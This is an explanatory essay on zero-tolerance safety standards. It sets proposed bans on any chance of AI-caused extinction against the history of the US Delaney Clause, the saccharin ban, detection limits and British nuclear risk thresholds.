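# Zero-tolerance standards for catastrophic risk and the Delaney Clause precedent

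## What zero tolerance can mean

A zero-tolerance standard permits no amount of a named risk, substance, outcome or activity, whatever its benefits. Under most safety law, including the rules for cars, medicines and power stations, regulators usually accept some chance of harm in return for a benefit and argue about how much. The best-known exception in American law is the Delaney Clause of 1958, which banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Some people now apply a similar standard to artificial intelligence, holding that no probability of AI-caused human extinction is acceptable. Bills in the United States and the United Kingdom would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans at most or all cognitive tasks.

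An official who believes any chance of extinction is too much could apply one of four rules when deciding whether a company may train its next model. She could refuse every model with a nonzero chance of causing extinction, or only those in which a test finds a dangerous ability. She could allow the training but require the company to reduce the danger toward zero over the years. Or she could ban the building of superintelligence regardless of the probability of extinction. A model might pass under one of these rules and fail under another.

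### Four zeros

The official's options correspond to four meanings of zero, each with a counterpart outside AI:

- Zero probability of harm: a reactor may run only if it has no chance of releasing radiation.
- Zero detectable amount: American meat inspectors allow no visible feces on a carcass.
- Zero as a long-term goal: Vision Zero, a road-safety policy, aims at a traffic system in which nobody dies.
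- Zero of an activity: British regulations of 1967 banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen.

Separating hazard from risk helps show how they differ. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work in Britain, distinguished the two in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm. Risk is the chance that someone is harmed, and most definitions also include how severe the harm would be. A drum of flammable liquid is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on how much liquid there is, how the owner stores it and who works nearby. Better storage lowers the risk, but only getting rid of the liquid removes both the risk and the hazard. Work on AI now uses the same vocabulary. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take their definition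 of risk, the probability and severity of harm to people, from an international safety standard, and describe risk management as eliminating risk or reducing it to an acceptable level. A zero-tolerance standard rules out the second option, so the risk must be eliminated.

A rule against any probability of harm is a rule about risk, and nobody can show that they meet it while the hazard exists. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), HSE told the British public that there is no such thing as "nil risk" and that even a remote risk could turn up. Regulators who want to come close to zero ask for something weaker. In the consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British reactors, expects operators to show the "practical elimination" of accidents that lead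 to large or early releases of radioactivity. An operator can do this by showing that the accident is physically impossible or, failing that, by showing with a high degree of confidence that safety measures make it extremely unlikely. The second option is demanding, but it still allows some risk.

The same draft states a preference for "inherently safe" designs, which eliminate a hazard rather than control it. Eliminating the hazard is the only dependable way to reduce the probability of harm to zero, so a rule against any probability of harm tends to become a ban on whatever creates the hazard. Even then, some probability remains because somebody may break the ban.

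A rule against any detectable amount is much easier to obey, since the product only has to pass a test. But how strict the rule is depends on the test's detection limit, the smallest amount it can reliably tell from none. For feces on a carcass, the limit is the inspector's eyesight, which changes slowly, but chemical tests improve quickly. If a laboratory's detection limit falls from one part per million to one part per billion, a ban on any detectable amount becomes a thousand times stricter without a vote in any legislature. *Regulation of Cancer-Causing Food Additives* (1981), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, reported that chemists could by then find substances in the range of parts per billion or trillion. Experts who wanted to change the Delaney Clause gave this as a main reason for thinking absolute safety unrealistic.

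A long-term goal of zero does not forbid anything on a given day, so it is not strictly a zero-tolerance standard, though people often cite it as one. A country that has adopted Vision Zero can still have road deaths without breaking any rule, and its engineers can still weigh costs when they choose which junction to rebuild.

Requiring zero of an activity, which can be called prohibition by conduct, works differently because the ban needs no estimate of the risk. An inspector has to find out whether a factory is making 2-naphthylamine, not how many cancers it would cause. Regulators weighed the danger when they made the rule and reviewed it, and enforcement does not repeat that step. HSE explained that the compound passes easily into vapor and is a potent carcinogen, so exposure is very hard to control, and that the effort of controlling it would be disproportionate because industry had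 alternatives. This kind of ban depends entirely on the definition of what is prohibited, and superintelligence has no equivalent of the chemical formula that defines 2-naphthylamine.

### The usual alternative: a numeric limit

Lawmakers who do not require zero risk often set a numerical limit instead. Britain's rules for nuclear power are an example. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the regulator, HSE, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear stations was tolerable. HSE divided risk into three zones. It treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional circumstances. A risk below 1 in 1,000,000 a year is "broadly acceptable". Between these limits the risk is "tolerable", which means that people live with it for the sake of a benefit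 and expect the operator to keep reducing it. The operator must add precautions until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

HSE chose these numbers by comparing them with risks people already ran. A risk of around 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. HSE divided this by ten for the public, who had not agreed to the risk, and noted that the result roughly matched the average chance of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was about the chance of being electrocuted at home. Later additions tightened the scheme for new reactors and for accidents with many victims.

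| Annual chance | What it marks in the British scheme |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Most that a worker should face |
| 1 in 10,000 | Most that a member of the public should face from a large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | HSE's benchmark for the public risk from a new nuclear station; also ONR's upper limit for accidents killing 100 or more |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Individual risk that is broadly acceptable |
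| 1 in 10,000,000 | Point below which ONR stops pressing over accidents killing 100 or more |

The one-in-a-million line partly resembles what American lawyers call a de minimis risk, one so small that the law treats it as none. Below the line, ONR's inspectors stop asking for improvements if the estimate is credible, but ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) states that the operator still has a legal duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable. ONR's policy on old nuclear sites is a closer match. Under that policy, a license holder stays responsible for a site until the leftover radioactivity gives the most exposed person less than a one-in-a-million chance of death a year. After that, the remaining risk is no longer a reason to hold the license holder responsible, even though it may not be zero.

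Numeric limits also have weaknesses, and one matters a great deal for extinction. The British figures for individual risk describe one person's chance of dying. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction would put everyone exactly on the line where risk becomes broadly acceptable. With roughly eight billion people alive, it would also amount to about 8,000 deaths a year on average, but the deaths would come all at once and leave no one alive. ONR's stricter figures for accidents killing 100 or more are more suitable, but nobody designed them for a loss of that size. HSE wrote in its 2001 document that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". A person who wants zero tolerance for extinction can therefore claim support from a mainstream regulator, but the support is thin. HSE's own examples of outright bans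 concern a carcinogen and work with lead, where the harm was likely or hard to control.

A second weakness is that someone has to estimate the risk. GAO warned Congress that different mathematical models of human cancer risk could give answers many orders of magnitude apart. An estimate that runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million covers all three British zones, so it can't show which one applies. Some of the Delaney Clause's defenders argued on these grounds that if nobody can quantify the risk, zero is the prudent choice. That is a serious argument, and it is stronger for AI than it was for food additives, where researchers could at least feed the substance to rats and count tumors.

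Someone also has to choose the number. HSE thought that Parliament and the public should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) went further, recommending that government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. The Treasury has said that the government will carry out all of the review's recommendations by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

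### Why finding nothing does not prove zero

It is tempting to think that a long enough record without accidents would settle the question. Statisticians have a simple way to see how little it settles. Let p be the chance of failure on any one trial, the same every time, and let the trials be independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect the next. The chance that a single trial goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n trials in a row all go well is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long clean run would be a freak. So look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

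(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Hence np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because any higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty. After 300 clean trials the bound is 1%. A surgeon who has performed an operation 300 times without a death could still have a death rate of one in a hundred.

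Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons. They complained that doctors read a complication rate of zero as a sign of safety. The paper took the rule from a 1983 paper co-written by the statistician Hanley and recommended it for samples of more than 30 cases. (At 30 it gives 10%, against an exact value of 9.5%.) Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages and can put the chance of a typo on any page below 15%. After 200 clean pages the figure is 1.5%. It falls in inverse proportion to the number of pages read, so it never reaches zero.

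Establishing the small probabilities that matter in catastrophic risk from a clean record alone would take too long. HSE stated in 1992 that the chance of a large release from a modern reactor was significantly lower than 1 in 100,000 a year. Demonstrating even 1 in 100,000 this way would take 300,000 reactor-years, or more than 8,500 years with the roughly 35 reactors Britain then had. HSE instead based its figure on probabilistic safety analysis, in which engineers trace the ways a plant can fail and combine the known failure rates of its parts. The method depends on understanding the parts, and nobody can test every combination of inputs to software. HSE thought one failure in 10,000 demands was the best claim anyone could justify for software, and it insisted on a simpler hardwired system as a backup. ONR does not use numerical risk estimates for security because an intelligent adversary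 plans around the defenses.

Frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose systems, fits the assumptions badly. Each new model is a different system, so the old model's clean record does not simply add to n. And for extinction, the count of past failures is always zero, because no one would be left to count one.

Critics of the rule of three reasonably object that it gives an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. Open University teaching material makes the same point about one-in-a-million risk figures, which are often upper limits on risks that could be far lower, or zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* shows that combining several upper limits gives a result more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from what is already known about the event and updating on the clean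 record, on the grounds that it is "better to be candid than conservative". An analyst who claims no prior knowledge must still choose how to express that ignorance. After 300 clean trials, two standard ways of doing so give average failure rates of 1 in 302 and 1 in 602.

These considerations affect how far above zero the estimate should be, but they can't bring it to zero, because no finite number of accident-free trials can reduce a positive starting probability to zero. A claim of exactly zero needs a different kind of reason, such as the absence of the hazard or a law of physics that rules the accident out.

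### Three tests for a zero rule

Any zero-tolerance rule, for food, roads or AI, can be judged by three tests. One is coherence, which requires that the thing the rule forbids can be zero and that a person who wanted to comply could know what to do. A ban on a named chemical easily passes this test, but a ban on any probability of harm is unlikely to pass if the activity is to continue.

A coherent rule may still be impossible to enforce. An inspector must be able to tell compliance from breach with the instruments available, and the answer should not depend on which laboratory or whose probability estimate the inspector uses.

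The last test is whether the rule defeats its own purpose. HSE observed that people who avoid one kind of risk usually choose others, knowingly or not. A ban can cause more harm than a looser limit if it drives people toward a more dangerous substitute or gives a company a reason not to run a test that would reveal a problem.

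## The Delaney Clause and the saccharin ban

In the 1940s an American food company could put a new chemical into bread or pickles without testing it first. The law prohibited poisonous additions to food, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to prove that a substance was poisonous, and a full set of animal tests took about three years. Winton Rankin, who joined the FDA as an inspector in 1939 and later became its deputy commissioner, recalled in the National Library of Medicine's *An Interview with Winton B. Rankin* (1973) that hundreds of new products were reaching the market and FDA scientists had to guess which to test first. They guessed right about thiourea, which kept sliced peaches from turning brown but caused cancer in test animals.

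### How the clause became law

Rankin recalled that the FDA's commissioner took the matter to Frank Keefe, an influential member of the House Appropriations Committee. Keefe persuaded the House to set up a select committee on chemicals in food, and James Delaney, a Democrat from New York, chaired it from 1950 to 1952. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) describes what followed. The National Cancer Institute told the committee that many chemical compounds caused cancer in animals, and it recommended cancer tests in several species before the government approved any chemical for use in food. The committee asked for new legislation. Congress passed a separate, more flexible law for pesticides in 1954, then turned to food additives.

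Delaney wanted the additives law to ban carcinogens explicitly. Witnesses who supported him at the hearings argued mainly that medical science could not establish a safe dose of a carcinogen. Some of them doubted that animal tests could show what would happen in people.

The FDA opposed a separate cancer clause because its own bill already barred any additive that had not been shown to be without hazard to health. The House committee's report of July 28, 1958 contained no such clause, but Delaney persuaded the committee to add one before the floor debate on August 13. The FDA's parent, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), wrote that singling out one class of disease "would be anomalous" but that it would not object if a mention of cancer would "allay any lingering apprehension". The committee acted so quickly that its chairman's prepared remarks still described the bill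 without the clause. Only one member, A. L. Miller of Nebraska, who had served on Delaney's committee, openly opposed the clause, saying that "it would be impossible to administer". Both houses passed the bill by large margins, and President Eisenhower signed it on September 6.

### What the words required

The Delaney Clause, which was still in the U.S. Code (2013), prohibits treating any additive as safe "if it is found to induce cancer". The finding can come from people or animals that ingested the additive, or from other tests "appropriate" for judging the safety of food additives.

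Merrill (1978), writing soon after he served as the FDA's chief counsel, examined the clause's wording in *Regulating Carcinogens in Food*. The law does not define "induce cancer", so FDA scientists must decide whether benign tumors count and whether an additive caused a tumor or only aggravated an existing condition. The agency used this freedom in the early 1970s to allow selenium, a nutrient, in animal feed. Some studies had linked selenium to cancer, but the FDA reasoned that the cancer resulted from liver damage caused by high doses, so smaller doses were acceptable.

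Because the clause says "man or animal," a tumor in a rat has the same legal weight as a tumor in a person. The word "appropriate" came from HEW, which objected that Delaney's draft would have covered any cancer in any test animal by any route of exposure. Under the final wording, a test that involves injecting an additive under the skin does not automatically count as evidence, and the FDA would ordinarily reject it.

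The FDA uses scientific judgment only to decide whether an additive causes cancer. Once it finds that one does, it may not approve the additive in any amount or consider any benefit. The clause depends entirely on the hazard rather than the risk, and a company can comply by leaving the substance out.

The clause covered fewer substances than its wording suggests, because it applied only to "food additives" and Congress defined the term narrowly. The definition excluded substances that qualified experts generally recognized as safe, such as salt and sugar, and substances that the FDA or the Department of Agriculture had approved before 1958. The clause also did not cover natural constituents of food, and separate provisions exempted most pesticide residues. Congress extended the ban to color additives in 1960, without an exemption for older colors, and to animal drugs in 1968.

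### Why zero was a defensible rule in 1958

A ban that ignored dose was easier to defend in 1958 than it became later, because nobody then knew how to find a safe dose. When Congress was considering the clause for color additives in 1960, HEW secretary Arthur Flemming said he had no basis for requesting discretion to set a safe level, since no one could tell him with any assurance how to set it. By then HEW and the FDA, which had resisted the clause two years earlier, were seeking it.

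The rule also seemed to require little sacrifice. Researchers had found only a handful of chemicals that caused cancer in animals, and many people in Congress regarded additives as optional, a way to make food look better or cost less. Chemists could not yet detect traces as small as later instruments would. Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, wrote that the clause might have caused little controversy if the class of food additives had stayed well defined, few compounds had turned out to be carcinogenic, and none of those had become popular.

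Rankin's memories of the FDA suggest another argument for a fixed rule, though he did not connect them with the clause. Lobbyists can bargain with officials over a numerical limit, but not if the officials have no power to approve any amount. In the 1930s the FDA's animal studies indicated that it should lower its limits on arsenic residues on apples. Growers and their representatives in Congress preferred a Public Health Service study that had found no detectable effect in people, and Congress used a spending bill to stop the FDA from researching the question. In the 1940s the FDA wanted a limit of five parts per million for the insecticide DDT on fruit. The Public Health Service asked for ten because it wanted DDT widely used against malaria, and the FDA had to accept seven. By 1973 Rankin thought that even five had been too high.

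*The 37 year history of the Delaney Clause* (1996) argues that the clause rested on a 1950s belief that environmental chemicals cause human cancers, whereas later research pointed to tobacco, alcohol, diet and viruses. It concludes that the clause "has not saved any lives". The criticism of the 1950s belief is much stronger than the conclusion, because nobody can count the cancers that would have come from additives that companies abandoned after a bad animal test or never developed because of the law.

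### The cranberry scare of 1959

On November 9, 1959, a few weeks before Thanksgiving, Flemming announced that some cranberries from Oregon and Washington contained aminotriazole, a weed killer that had caused thyroid cancer in rats. He advised shoppers not to buy cranberries unless they knew where the berries came from. A person would have had to eat thousands of pounds of contaminated berries to match the dose that harmed the rats.

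Some grocery stores stopped stocking cranberry products, and sales of fresh cranberries fell by more than 60%. FDA chemists hurried to test the crop and eventually cleared 99% of it, but the industry lost more than $40 million. The federal government later paid growers about $8 million in compensation.

The legal basis for the warning was probably the pesticide law of 1954 rather than the Delaney Clause, at least for fresh berries. Residues on a raw crop came under that law, and the definition of a food additive excluded them. According to a National Academies account of the law, the FDA could set a pesticide tolerance of zero and seize any raw crop with more than the legal residue. Many accounts nevertheless present the scare as the first use of the Delaney Clause. Little, writing for History.com, calls the clause the legal basis for the warning, and UF/IFAS (2024), a University of Florida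 agricultural service, also links the scare to the clause.

The timing also points to the pesticide law. According to a letter on the produce-trade site Perishable Pundit, the FDA confiscated three million pounds of cranberries over aminotriazole in 1957, a year before the clause existed. The letter is weak evidence, but Merrill's 1978 article supports the same conclusion. He counted only three substances against which the FDA had expressly invoked the clause by 1977, and aminotriazole was not one of them. A popular history, In The Past Lane's *The Great Cranberry Scare of 1959*, attributes the announcement to a misreading of the clause by Flemming.

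The Delaney Clause could have applied to canned cranberry sauce, because a pesticide residue in processed food could count as an additive if it exceeded the limit for the raw crop. But Flemming was giving advice, and he needed neither the clause nor the law on raw crops to do that. Sales collapsed after Flemming's press conference, so the episode is better evidence of how shoppers react to a cancer warning than of how the clause worked.

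### Saccharin and the Canadian rats

Artificial sweeteners tested public support for bans much more directly. In 1969 the government banned cyclamates, a popular group of sweeteners, after rats that ate a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin developed bladder tumors. Merrill's list of express uses of the clause also omits cyclamates. The ban left saccharin, which Americans had used since the early 1900s, as the only non-nutritive sweetener allowed in American food.

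The clause did not originally apply to saccharin because the FDA classed it as generally recognized as safe. The agency withdrew that status in 1972, which made saccharin a food additive. Tests by the FDA and a Wisconsin research foundation then found bladder tumors in rats. In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences could not determine whether saccharin or an impurity in it had caused the tumors.

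Canadian government scientists tried to settle the question by giving some rats sodium saccharin, at 5% of their diet, and others ortho-toluenesulfonamide, the most suspected impurity. The experiment covered two generations. The parents ate saccharin before and during pregnancy, and their offspring ate the same diet until death.

More of the rats on saccharin developed bladder tumors, mostly males. Arnold (1983), in *Two-generation saccharin bioassays*, reviewed this and similar experiments and judged it highly unlikely that impurities or urinary stones explained the cancers. The second generation had more tumors than the first, but *Saccharin Risks*, a chapter in a 1977 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, calculated that chance alone would produce such a difference about half the time. The result raised the suspicion, but did not establish, that exposure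 in the womb was especially dangerous.

The rats' diet was 5% saccharin, at least 500 times the concentration in a sweetened soft drink, which *Saccharin and cancer* puts at no more than 0.01%. Toxicologists use large doses because rats live for only about two years and laboratories can afford only small groups of them. If none of 50 rats develops a tumor, the rule of three still allows for a cancer risk of up to 6%, which would be catastrophic in a food that millions of people eat. A large dose makes a weak effect visible, but someone then has to estimate the risk at ordinary doses.

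The FDA estimated that drinking one can of saccharin-sweetened soda every day would raise a person's risk of bladder cancer by between zero and four in 10,000, although the Delaney Clause made such an estimate legally irrelevant. If the estimate covers a 70-year lifetime, as such estimates usually do, the upper figure is about six in a million a year. Britain's later numerical scheme would class a risk of death of that size as "tolerable".

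The FDA was already tolerating larger risks elsewhere in the food supply. It treated aflatoxin, a carcinogen that mold produces on peanuts, as an unavoidable contaminant to which the clause did not apply. Merrill reported that the agency estimated the cancer risk from average consumption at permitted levels to be between 24 and 110 in 10,000. The low end of that range is six times the highest estimate for saccharin.

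### The proposed ban and the 1977 Act

On March 9, 1977, the FDA announced that the Canadian study had confirmed that saccharin causes cancer in animals, and that the sweetener must be removed from food. The public reacted with disbelief. Critics asked why the government would ban a sweetener while leaving cigarettes on sale, and many ridiculed the doses used in the study. Congressman Andrew Jacobs proposed a label warning that Canadians had found saccharin "dangerous to your rat's health". Diabetics had a more serious complaint, since saccharin let them eat sweet food without sugar.

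James Martin, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, attacked the experiment itself. He told the House that saccharin had no significant effect at 2% of the diet, and that tumors became significantly more common only when two generations of rats received 5%. He suggested that the overdose might be physically irritating the bladder.

Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the Saccharin Study and Labeling Act in June. The Senate passed it by 87 votes to 7 in September and the House by 375 to 23 in October. President Carter signed it on November 23. The Act barred the FDA for 18 months from restricting saccharin, ordered studies of the sweetener and of food-safety law, and required a label warning that the product "may be hazardous to your health" and that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Congress renewed the moratorium in 1980 and again in later years. The Delaney Clause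 continued to apply to other additives.

### What researchers later found

Arnold wrote in 1983 that scientists still did not know how saccharin caused the tumors. A new experiment that year gave them a clue. Tumors became more common as saccharin rose from 4% to 7.5% of the rats' diet, but 1% produced no increase. *Sweet Truth* (1984), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, cited the result as evidence of a threshold below which saccharin was harmless. It also cited 31 tests on 15 chemicals. In all but four tests, the relationship between dose and cancer was not linear. These findings undermined the assumption that a small dose must carry a proportionally small risk, although a threshold in rats did not by itself prove that people had one.

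Researchers later worked out the mechanism, which was close to Martin's suggestion about irritation. Large doses of sodium saccharin change a rat's urine so that tiny crystals containing calcium phosphate form in it. The crystals injure the bladder lining, the surviving cells divide rapidly to repair the damage, and the repeated division leads to tumors. Male rats are especially vulnerable because of the composition of their urine. Human urine differs enough that scientists do not expect the same process in people.

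The consumer group CSPI still advises people to avoid saccharin. It points to animal studies that found cancers in other organs and to a National Cancer Institute study that linked artificial sweeteners with bladder cancer in people. It also notes that the diet-food industry began pressing governments in 1997 to remove saccharin from their lists of carcinogens, and that other animal and human studies found no cancer risk. The US government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000, and Congress repealed the label requirement that December, 23 years after introducing it.

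### Why Congress stepped in

Congress's decision to block the saccharin ban now looks right. The rat mechanism makes the FDA's proposal look needless, and the comparison with aflatoxin makes it look arbitrary. But Congress voted years before scientists understood the mechanism, which is the best evidence for its decision. If the rats had turned out to be a good guide to human cancer, the same votes would have kept a carcinogen in diet soda, with only a label to warn people.

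The FDA also had reasons besides the clause for the ban. Its officials had claimed in 1958 and 1960 that a substance that caused cancer in animals could not meet even the ordinary safety requirement. Between the early 1950s and 1977, the agency forbade 14 food constituents because they caused cancer in laboratory animals, but it expressly invoked the clause for only three. It might have moved against saccharin without the clause, though it would have had more room to change its mind. Even under the clause, the FDA might have been able to avoid a ban if scientists had known in 1977 how saccharin caused cancer in animals. It could have argued, as it had for selenium, that the cancer resulted from an injury that occurred only at high doses.

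Another explanation is that an absolute rule fails first where the product is popular. The other two substances in Merrill's count, Flectol H and Chronaline, meant nothing to most shoppers, and no mass protest saved them. In 2018 the FDA withdrew approval for several synthetic flavorings that had caused cancer in animals. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Food Additive Reform* quotes the agency's statement that the flavorings were safe for people at the levels in food and that the clause left it no choice. Congress did not intervene, which suggests that an absurd result is not enough to make it act. This result was more absurd than the saccharin ban, because the regulator itself said the banned products were safe.

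Popularity does not fully explain why Congress overrode the saccharin ban, since millions of people had also used cyclamates and the 1969 ban on them stood. The most obvious difference is that soda makers could switch to saccharin in 1969 but had no other approved artificial sweetener in 1977. These cases are too few to prove a general rule about politics, but in them Congress overrode a ban only when it would have removed the last product of its kind.

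## Better detection, carcinogenic traces and Red No. 3

Unlike the saccharin in soda, some substances that caused trouble under the Delaney Clause were ones nobody wanted in food, such as drug residues in beef, chemicals that leaked from plastic bottles and impurities in dyes. The law could count these as additives or parts of additives. Soda makers knew how much saccharin they had added, but whether an inspector found one of these unwanted substances depended on the laboratory's equipment.

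### How a fixed zero became stricter

In the early 1950s chemists tested food for pesticides mostly by comparing colors against standard solutions. According to Merrill, laboratories usually reported anything below 0.05 parts per million as zero, and did so in good faith. Later methods, which separate a mixture into its components before measuring them, made the tests more than a thousand times as sensitive. In a survey from 1980 to 1982, FDA scientists found 60 chemicals in 120 foods. Thirty-nine of the chemicals were at levels that a chemist in 1955 would probably have missed.

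Toxicologists were finding more carcinogens over the same period. In 1957 a National Cancer Institute scientist who wanted to ban carcinogenic additives could name only four direct food additives, eight food colors and three classes of contaminants as likely targets. By 1984 the institute had tested about 200 chemicals in eight years and judged 60% of them carcinogenic, although it had probably chosen the more suspicious ones to test. So chemists could find smaller traces of a longer list of forbidden substances, while the wording of the clause stayed the same.

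Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that farmers gave to cattle to make them grow faster, shows how a better test can make the same food unlawful. DES causes cancer in animals. Under a law that forbids any detectable residue, a beef liver containing five parts per billion of DES would have been lawful in 1958, when tests could detect nothing below about 100 parts per billion. It would have been unlawful by 1970, when the FDA generally demanded tests that could detect two parts per billion. A 100-gram serving contains half a microgram of DES in both cases, and the person who eats it runs the same risk.

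Better instruments make a ban on any detectable amount stricter, but they make a numeric limit easier to enforce. If the law allowed ten parts per billion, the better test would show that the liver complied, which the old test was too crude to do.

### The exemption for animal drugs

DES also gave Congress its first reason to loosen the clause. The FDA had approved several DES products before 1958, and the new law left those approvals in place. After 1958 the agency stopped approving new ones. Farmers kept using DES but could buy it only from companies that already had approval.

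Congress responded in 1962 with an amendment called the DES proviso. It allows a carcinogenic additive in animal feed if the additive does not harm the animals and if a test approved by the FDA will find "no residue" in their meat, milk or eggs. *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, recounts the debate, in which Representative Leonor Sullivan warned that new tests too often revealed harmful residues that earlier tests had missed. The government had already spent $10 million removing hormone-treated chickens from the market for this reason. She moved to delete the proviso and lost. HEW had assured the industry in 1960 that it did not intend "a never-ending search for more and more delicate methods".

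Sullivan's warning soon proved correct for DES. Before 1971, tests found no DES in beef liver if farmers stopped giving it 48 hours before slaughter. In 1971, new tests did find it, so the FDA extended the waiting period to seven days. By 1972, the agency knew that residues lasted at least that long. When scientists gave cattle implants of radioactively labeled DES, they could still detect the drug after 120 days. The FDA withdrew its approvals in 1972 and 1973, lost in court on procedural grounds, and ended the use of DES in livestock in 1979.

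The agency also had to decide how sensitive a test for any other drug should be. At first it asked for the best test available, but chemists kept inventing better ones, so the approvals had to be constantly revised. It then asked for a test that could detect two parts per billion for every drug, which treated strong and weak carcinogens alike.

In 1973 the FDA proposed basing the required sensitivity of the test on the cancer risk instead. A company would use animal experiments to estimate how much of its drug people could eat before the added risk of cancer became significant, and would then supply a test able to detect that amount. More potent carcinogens would need more sensitive tests. The FDA ignored residues too small for the approved test to detect. It first set the threshold for significant risk at a lifetime risk of one in 100 million, then raised it to one in a million in 1977,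 saying that this would not significantly compromise public health.

The rules the FDA eventually adopted went further and defined "no residue" as any concentration below the level of significant risk, even if a test had detected it. In 1995 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the agency that it could not do this. The FDA could reject a test for being too crude, and it did not have to adopt the most sensitive one, but if an approved test found any residue, the exemption no longer applied.

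The same opinion conceded in a footnote that the FDA could get practically the same result by approving a test just sensitive enough to detect a significant risk. Any trace the test detected would be illegal, and smaller traces would go undetected. This solves the enforcement problem because every laboratory knows which test to run, but it makes the definition of zero depend on a judgment about acceptable risk.

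### Bottles, impurities and hair dye

Food packaging raised an even harder question, because in theory some of every package ends up in the food. In 1975 the FDA allowed Monsanto to make drink bottles from a plastic based on acrylonitrile. A little unreacted acrylonitrile stays in the plastic, and the FDA let up to 300 parts per billion pass into the drink. The agency suspended its approval two years later, after early results suggested that the chemical harmed laboratory animals. Coca-Cola was then about to start using the bottles.

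Monsanto then produced a bottle with much less acrylonitrile in its walls. A test that could detect ten parts per billion found none in the liquid. The FDA's commissioner, Donald Kennedy, banned the bottle anyway. Tests on older bottles had shown acrylonitrile moving into the contents, and he projected that some must also escape from the new one. At one point he wrote that any amount of migration was enough to make a substance a food additive.

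In *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy*, Judge Leventhal (1979) reasoned that Congress could not have meant that every contact with food creates an additive. He acknowledged that the second law of thermodynamics seemed to support the commissioner, since it implies that any two substances in contact will mix to some degree. But the commissioner had to find, with a fair degree of confidence, that more than an insignificant amount reached the food. He could rely on a projection based on reliable data, and he could ignore an amount too small to raise any health concern. The court sent the case back to the FDA.

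During the dispute, the limit of detection fell from ten parts per billion to 0.1. The new tests could have helped either side, because a more sensitive test can show that a projected risk is absent or reveal one that nobody suspected. Monsanto's expert claimed the tests supported his view that, below a certain level, the plastic holds its acrylonitrile so firmly that none escapes. The FDA said the new evidence supported the ban.

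The case illustrates the coherence problem. A manufacturer can avoid adding a chemical, but it cannot guarantee that no molecule leaves a container. Leventhal avoided requiring that guarantee by interpreting the words "food additive" rather than the Delaney Clause, which the FDA had not used against the bottle.

The FDA also relied on definitions to avoid applying the Delaney Clause. In 1974 it reasoned that industrial pollutants such as PCBs, which reach fish through rivers, were not food additives because they served no purpose in food. In 1980 it approved lead acetate for hair dye, although the compound causes cancer in rats and mice that eat it. Small amounts pass through the scalp, but the FDA estimated that they add less than 1% to the lead already in a person's body. It concluded that feeding experiments were not "appropriate" tests of a hair dye. Merrill thought the FDA had asserted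 this conclusion more than argued for it.

Carcinogenic impurities led the FDA to adopt a more general rule. Using a better method, chemists found p-toluidine, which causes cancer in animals, in Green No. 6, a dye already in use. They then found it in Green No. 5, which is made from Green No. 6, at levels between 0.57 and 2.54 parts per million. Neither dye had itself caused cancer in animal tests. Before 1977 the FDA would have refused such dyes. Under its "constituents policy" of 1982, it applied the Delaney Clause only to the additive as a whole. If the additive had not caused cancer, the agency used a risk estimate to decide whether the impurity made it unsafe. For Green No. 6, the estimated cancer risk was between one in 15 million and one in 150 million.

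Glenn Scott, a persistent critic of the FDA, challenged the approval of Green No. 5, but a federal appeals court upheld the approval in *Scott v. FDA* (1984). The policy fits the words of the clause, since nobody had found that the dye itself caused cancer, but its scientific basis is weaker. If no dose of p-toluidine is free of risk, a dye that contains even a diluted amount carries some risk. An experiment on a few hundred rats could easily miss a risk that small, as the rule of three shows. The outcome depends on whether scientists test the impurity alone or mixed into the dye.

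The FDA approved Monsanto's bottle on the same reasoning in 1984, since the acrylonitrile was a constituent and not the additive itself.

### Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19

None of these exceptions covered an additive that people used deliberately and that had itself caused cancer in animals. In June 1985 the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, claimed discretion over this case too. *FDA May Apply De Minimis Concept to Review Ten Color Additives*, a report in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, describes how he refused a request from the consumer group Public Citizen to ban ten dyes, saying that he could approve them if their risks were de minimis. Later that year the agency put a number on de minimis risk. It proposed to ban methylene chloride from cosmetics but let companies keep using it to decaffeinate coffee, because even heavy coffee drinkers faced a lifetime risk no higher than one in a million.

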